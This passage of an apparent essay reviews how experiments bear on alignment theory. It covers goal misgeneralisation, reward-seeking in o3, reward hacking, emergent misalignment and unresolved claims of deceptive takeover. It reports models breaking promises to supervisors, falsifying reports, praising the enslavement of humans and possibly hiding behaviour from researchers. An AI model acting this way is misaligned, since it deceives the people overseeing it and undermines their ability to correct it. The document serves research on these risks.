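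String theory is his example of work that outsiders cannot evaluate. He doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could judge a new result in the field, even if someone divided the job into small parts and AI systems debated the issues in front of them. Researchers could test a less extreme version by keeping recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields could use the system to reproduce them. If it worked, outsiders could check more of string theorists' calculations, but they would have no more evidence about whether strings exist.

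One reader objected to Carlsmith that normal science depends on conceptual work too. The reader's example was that sources disagree about whether nerve cells reabsorb certain chemical messengers in about 1 millisecond or about 10. The reader thought the shorter figure came from measuring how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between cells and wrongly assuming that reabsorption removes it. Repeating both experiments would just produce the same two numbers. People can usually check whether an AI system is right when it points out a bad assumption like this, but if it reports that a paper has no such problem, they can't easily tell whether it missed one. Carlsmith replied that companies also need to solve this problem to automate biology or AI research, so they have good reason to work on it. But he noted that mistakes in those fields may be less serious. A failed training run costs money,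 but people might not get a second try if the argument that a dangerous system is safe turns out to be flawed.

### Measuring how well AI systems choose experiments

TasteVal tests how well a model designs experiments and learns from their results, which is one part of research taste. It has eight machine-learning tasks, such as choosing training data. The model describes an experiment in words, and a second model writes the code, runs it on a single processor and reports the results. The second model is always the same, so that the scores mainly reflect the choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each task.

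If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 per cent range of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled only about every 15 months.

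TasteVal's scores depend on how the experiments turn out, so they are an external check on taste. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments. The models have closed about half the gap between a baseline that repeats the previous score and the best predictions that random variation allows.

However, the tasks are deliberately easy to check. Scoring usually takes less than 10 minutes, and models can see how their work is scored. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. Four tasks are too few for either drop to be statistically significant, but a drop is what one would expect if models rely on quick feedback. The best experts were also more careful about noise. They first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored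 any improvement smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 submissions by models, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this is weak evidence that models can't invent one. A larger limit on applying these results to alignment theory is that every task came with its problem already chosen, whereas theorists have to choose their own problems and definitions.

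### When checking stays slow

AI systems can speed up writing theories much more easily than checking them. In an invented example, 1 per cent of proposed ideas are sound, and reviewers like 90 per cent of the sound ideas and 10 per cent of the others. Experimenters can test 20 ideas a year. If theorists produce 100 ideas a year, reviewers like about 11, and experimenters test all of those and confirm about one sound idea.

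If AI systems raise production to 1,000 ideas a year, reviewers like 108, of which 9 are sound. Experimenters can still test only 20 of these, and they confirm about 1.7 sound ideas. Ten times as many ideas therefore lead to less than twice as many confirmed ones. The other 88 go untested, and other researchers may start to build on them even though about 81 are wrong. The result would be worse if developers trained the systems to win reviewers' approval, because the systems could learn to make unsound ideas more appealing.

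Reviewers of alignment research often disagree, even when the work is experimental. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from safety researchers' preferences between research proposals. At first, the raters' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent when raters discussed their scores and Anthropic kept only the confident ones. Anthropic estimates 77 per cent agreement on the 92 comparisons in the final benchmark. A model that does well on TASTE can predict which proposals experienced researchers prefer, but those may or may not be the proposals that would work.

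Carlsmith proposes using automated experimental research to improve methods of checking, then applying those methods to conceptual work. The invented example shows why the order matters. Once production reaches 1,000 ideas a year, doubling it again would add no confirmed ideas, but doubling the number of tests would double the number confirmed.

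## What experiments on AI models have shown about alignment theory

Alignment theorists made several of their main claims years before anyone could test them. Researchers have since run experiments that bear on at least three: that training can give a system a goal its developers did not choose, that capable systems develop coherent preferences, and that different systems learn the same concepts. If these experiments could have contradicted the claims, alignment theory is more open to correction by experiment than its critics suggest.

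### Goals that training did not specify

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues considered what happens if training produces an optimiser, a system that searches through possible actions for ones that score well by an objective of its own. That objective only has to give good results in the situations that come up during training. They warned that in other situations the system's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". In their example, an agent learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, it might skilfully find its way to the red objects instead.

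In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues did almost exactly this with a video game, rewarding an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end as before. The result closely matches the prediction, but the prediction was already fairly likely to hold, because John Zech and colleagues had found in 2018 that a program for detecting pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray.

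Hubinger and his colleagues took more of a risk in suggesting that training would produce optimisers at all. They expected this to be more likely when training is varied, and gave a toy model of why. Suppose training can apply a total amount of optimisation $P$ to a network that will face $N$ kinds of situation, each needing different behaviour. If the network can do an amount of search $x$ for itself, and giving it this ability costs $f(x)$, then the optimisation available in each situation is

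$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

As an invented example, let $P$ be 10,000 and $f(x)$ be $x^2$. With 10 kinds of situation, the best value of $x$ is 5, and nearly all the optimisation comes from tuning the network's behaviour directly. With 200 kinds, the best value is 100, and training uses all its optimisation power to develop the network's ability to search.

Hubinger and colleagues also thought that a network trained to play chess well, with no search built in, would plausibly have to learn something like a search. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network inside Leela, a chess program modelled on AlphaZero. In positions with a single best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal numbers about 92 per cent of the time. This is some evidence for the prediction, although a network could look ahead along one line without comparing several.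 Hubinger and colleagues had admitted that nobody had a general and precise definition of an optimiser, so it is hard to say what would settle the question.

### Models that try to please their graders

A newer experiment looked for one unintended goal in a commercial model. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether this teaches models to act on what they believe the grader rewards, which the paper calls reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that cares about the developers' wishes.

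To separate them, the researchers had an AI model write thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts. In one set, the grader wanted one thing and the company's leaders wanted the opposite. The other set swapped their preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and compared how the copies behaved. Models sometimes behave differently when they believe they are in training or being tested, so the researchers used training, not the prompt, to teach the copies what the grader and leaders wanted.

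They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run, before any safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish the job only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
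|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. The same pattern appeared in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

When Højmark and colleagues set the preferences of users, the company's leaders and EU law against each other in tests of coding style, behaviour changed comparatively little between early and late versions. Only the grader's influence clearly grew, which suggests that later versions were not simply better at absorbing documents. The method also gave sensible results on two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tests the models could cheat on. In one test of style, the grader's influence rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model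 and from 2 to 15 in the other.

This is strong evidence that training can produce goals the developers did not intend, but it only partly fits the 2019 theory. Hubinger and his colleagues worried mainly about systems that pursue something other than the training objective, like the agent that goes for red objects. A reward-seeker does pursue the training score, which is a problem because the score differs from what the developers want. The 2019 paper also described deceptive alignment, in which a system satisfies the training objective only as a means to some other goal. Højmark's method cannot show whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

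Reward-seeking is also different from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a video-game boat that spins in circles to collect points. The boat has no concept of a grader, so it is hacking without seeking reward. Conversely, a model might decide not to cheat on a test because it expects a grader to notice. Its behaviour would look fine, which makes reward-seeking hard to detect.

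The o3 result comes from one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (4 December 2026), vigji reported trying the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and not finding the effect. The "No" in the post's title is too confident, because Højmark and his colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just mean a poor set-up. The failed replication is still a reason to doubt that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

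### Predicting which traits will spread

A theory of alignment would be easier to test if it predicted how much a trait will spread, and researchers have begun to work on this. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They want to replace the qualitative arguments that dominate the subject, and report verifying the framework on several models and training set-ups.

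Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 20 per cent of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent, so the average success rate is 52 per cent. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, the share with reasoning about the grader rises to $0.2 \times 0.6/0.52$, or about 23 per cent. Biologists use the Price equation for such calculations. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to AI training and finds, in a small simulation, that a trait spreads even if it only tends to accompany good actions. This result nearly follows from the mathematics alone, so it is more a check of the method than a test of a theory of AI.

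*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, uses a toy model to make the riskier prediction that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick that works in only one training environment is practised only there, whereas reasoning about the grader can help in all of them. Hubinger's toy model favours search for much the same reason. Højmark's experiment does not test this prediction, because it compared stages of one run rather than runs with more and less varied tasks. *Physics of RL* proposes a direct test: train small models on different numbers of environments and measure how well each skill transfers.

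The post's author hopes alignment will become an exact science, and thinks this is possible only if most details of training have little effect on the outcome and a few large-scale quantities control it. Physicists who defended naturalness as the autonomy of scales had a similar hope about high-energy physics. Alignment researchers can at least test theirs on small models. The author calls whether the hope holds an empirical question, and admits that several assumptions in the post's model are unrealistic, including that getting better at a task by ordinary means does not improve the reward-seeking approach to it.

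### Coherent preferences

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-improving AI systems will "want to be rational". A system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with but less money. Omohundro thought such a system would notice the waste and make its preferences consistent.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for consistency in language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes, then checked whether a single scale of utility could account for the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the chance of choosing A over B is

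$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 apart and both spreads are 1, the model should choose A about 76 per cent of the time. Consistency is not automatic, since choosing at random among three outcomes produces a cycle a quarter of the time. Mazeika and his colleagues found that more capable models had more coherent preferences.

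The result is in the direction Omohundro predicted, but the experiment did not test his reason for the prediction. The models were answering questions and lost nothing by being inconsistent. More capable models may be more consistent about everything, including questions unrelated to values. A useful control would be to ask the same models which of two cities is larger. If their consistency about cities rose just as fast with capability, the result would be weak evidence about goals.

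It is also unclear how stable the preferences are. In another 2025 study, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers to questions about values changed a great deal with the question's format. A utility scale that fits answers in one format may therefore not predict answers in another, let alone what a model does when it can act. Omohundro's argument is about action, so this prediction has much weaker support than the one about unintended goals.

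### Whether different systems learn the same concepts

In 2021 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" will learn approximately the same high-level concepts, because the world makes some concepts useful. If he is right, an AI system might learn a concept such as "tree", or even "what people value", in a form people could find and use.

The closest experimental work concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation. The hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, their representations become more alike, even if one network learned from pictures and another from text.

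The lists have different lengths in different networks, so researchers compare the relations between inputs. One method takes, say, 1,000 captioned photographs and finds each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. Unrelated models would share about 1 per cent of these neighbours by chance. Another method, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses all the similarities at once:

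$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

Here $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of inputs $i$ and $j$ in one network, after centring, and $L_{ij}$ is the same for the other network. A score of 1 means the two patterns of similarity match perfectly.

High similarity scores can be misleading. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.612 for trained language models but 0.864 for untrained ones, whose weights are random. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the networks' shared design, and in this study training made them less alike. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance similarity by shuffling the inputs, so that any remaining similarity had to be accidental. According to the summary of their results in *What Converges in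 the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared after this correction, but the rise in shared neighbours remained. Larger models are increasingly alike in which inputs they represent as close together, but not in how far apart they represent them.

Researchers dispute even this more modest conclusion. Studies often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and keep the highest similarity score. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), correcting that maximum for chance can itself remove the trend in CKA, so the loss of the trend doesn't rule out wider convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus about what the networks are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the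 agreement may be spurious correlation.

Part of the difficulty is that the hypothesis doesn't specify what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge whether the hypothesis is true until this is specified. If two representations count as the same whenever a linear formula converts one into the other, then with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 numbers representing each input, such a formula almost always exists, even for networks that have nothing in common. If the distances between the inputs' representations must match exactly, hardly any two networks will count as having the same representation.

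These experiments give Wentworth's claim some support but fall well short of establishing it. Two models can both represent two photographs as similar without sharing a concept that people would recognise, and none of the comparisons involves a concept like human values. Many of the models also learned from text that people wrote or photographs that people chose, so their representations may match because of the data. Højmark's experiment relies on a version of Wentworth's idea, because it works only if the model's concepts of a grader, a user and a developer match the ones in the fake documents. The researchers expect this of capable models, which they think benefit from learning such "natural abstractions". The method worked on o3, which is modest evidence that they were right.

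### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a surprising effect that they called emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect vanished when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security, so the code alone did not cause it.

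Before releasing their paper, Betley and colleagues also checked whether experts would have expected the results. They showed researchers a list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results very surprising. Most fields skip this step, which matters because people easily convince themselves afterwards that they knew all along. Asking for probabilities would have been even better, because Betley could have scored them. Yudkowsky also wrote that he would not have predicted the result. He thought it might be good news, because it suggested that a model's good traits are linked.

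Other researchers have since found the effect in many models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes work that produced it in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The change to the network can be as small as a single rank-1 adapter, which alters a table of weights by adding the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, that takes 8,192 numbers instead of almost 17 million. The affected models can still refuse openly harmful requests, so the effect is different from removing their safeguards.

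The misalignment also appears much more on some questions than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal response to a question before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. The narrow training therefore seems to act on connections the model already had.

Emergent misalignment is another case of training producing a goal that nobody specified, but theorists could say so only in retrospect, just as physicists could claim the pion masses as a success for naturalness only in retrospect. Hubinger's theory gave no reason to expect that training a model on bad code would lead it to praise enslaving people, and it would have fitted equally well if the model had only written worse code.

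### How much the matches are worth

The main weakness of the predictions is that most are merely claims that something can happen. Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee estimated the charm quark's mass before its discovery, and a very different mass would have counted against them. No comparable result could have counted against Hubinger's prediction that capabilities might generalise while objectives do not, because a single example is enough to confirm it. Suppose researchers try 20 different set-ups to find some predicted effect, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of producing it for unrelated reasons. The chance that at least one produces it is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88 per cent, so theorists would usually seem to be right even if their reasoning were worthless.

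Researchers also often design an experiment to produce the effect they are looking for. Hubinger and his colleagues expected this, writing that producing an optimiser in the systems of 2019 would require an artificial set-up. Langosco's team deliberately put the coin in the same place every time. Such experiments can show that an effect is possible, but not how often it happens. The o3 result is better evidence, because OpenAI had trained that model to be capable, not to seek reward, but the researchers still invented the conflict between the grader and the company's leaders.

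Later models may also differ from the ones researchers have tested. Højmark and his colleagues reduced this problem by comparing several stages of training, but they doubt their method will keep working. A more capable model might realise that someone has implanted its beliefs and hide how it would otherwise behave.

### What no experiment has tested

The claim that worries theorists most is that a system that has behaved well throughout training will turn on its developers once it has a real chance to take power. No experiment has tested this claim, because nobody can safely run one.

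Much of the mathematical work is also untested. Nobody has shown that any trained model approximates a logical inductor, or what behaviour would indicate that one does. Researchers have measured whether particular models let people switch them off, but not whether a system that efficiently pursues a goal could remain corrigible as it became much more capable. Wentworth has precise mathematical definitions of a natural concept, but the experiments on shared representations do not use them. Altair's theory of agency is not yet developed enough to test.
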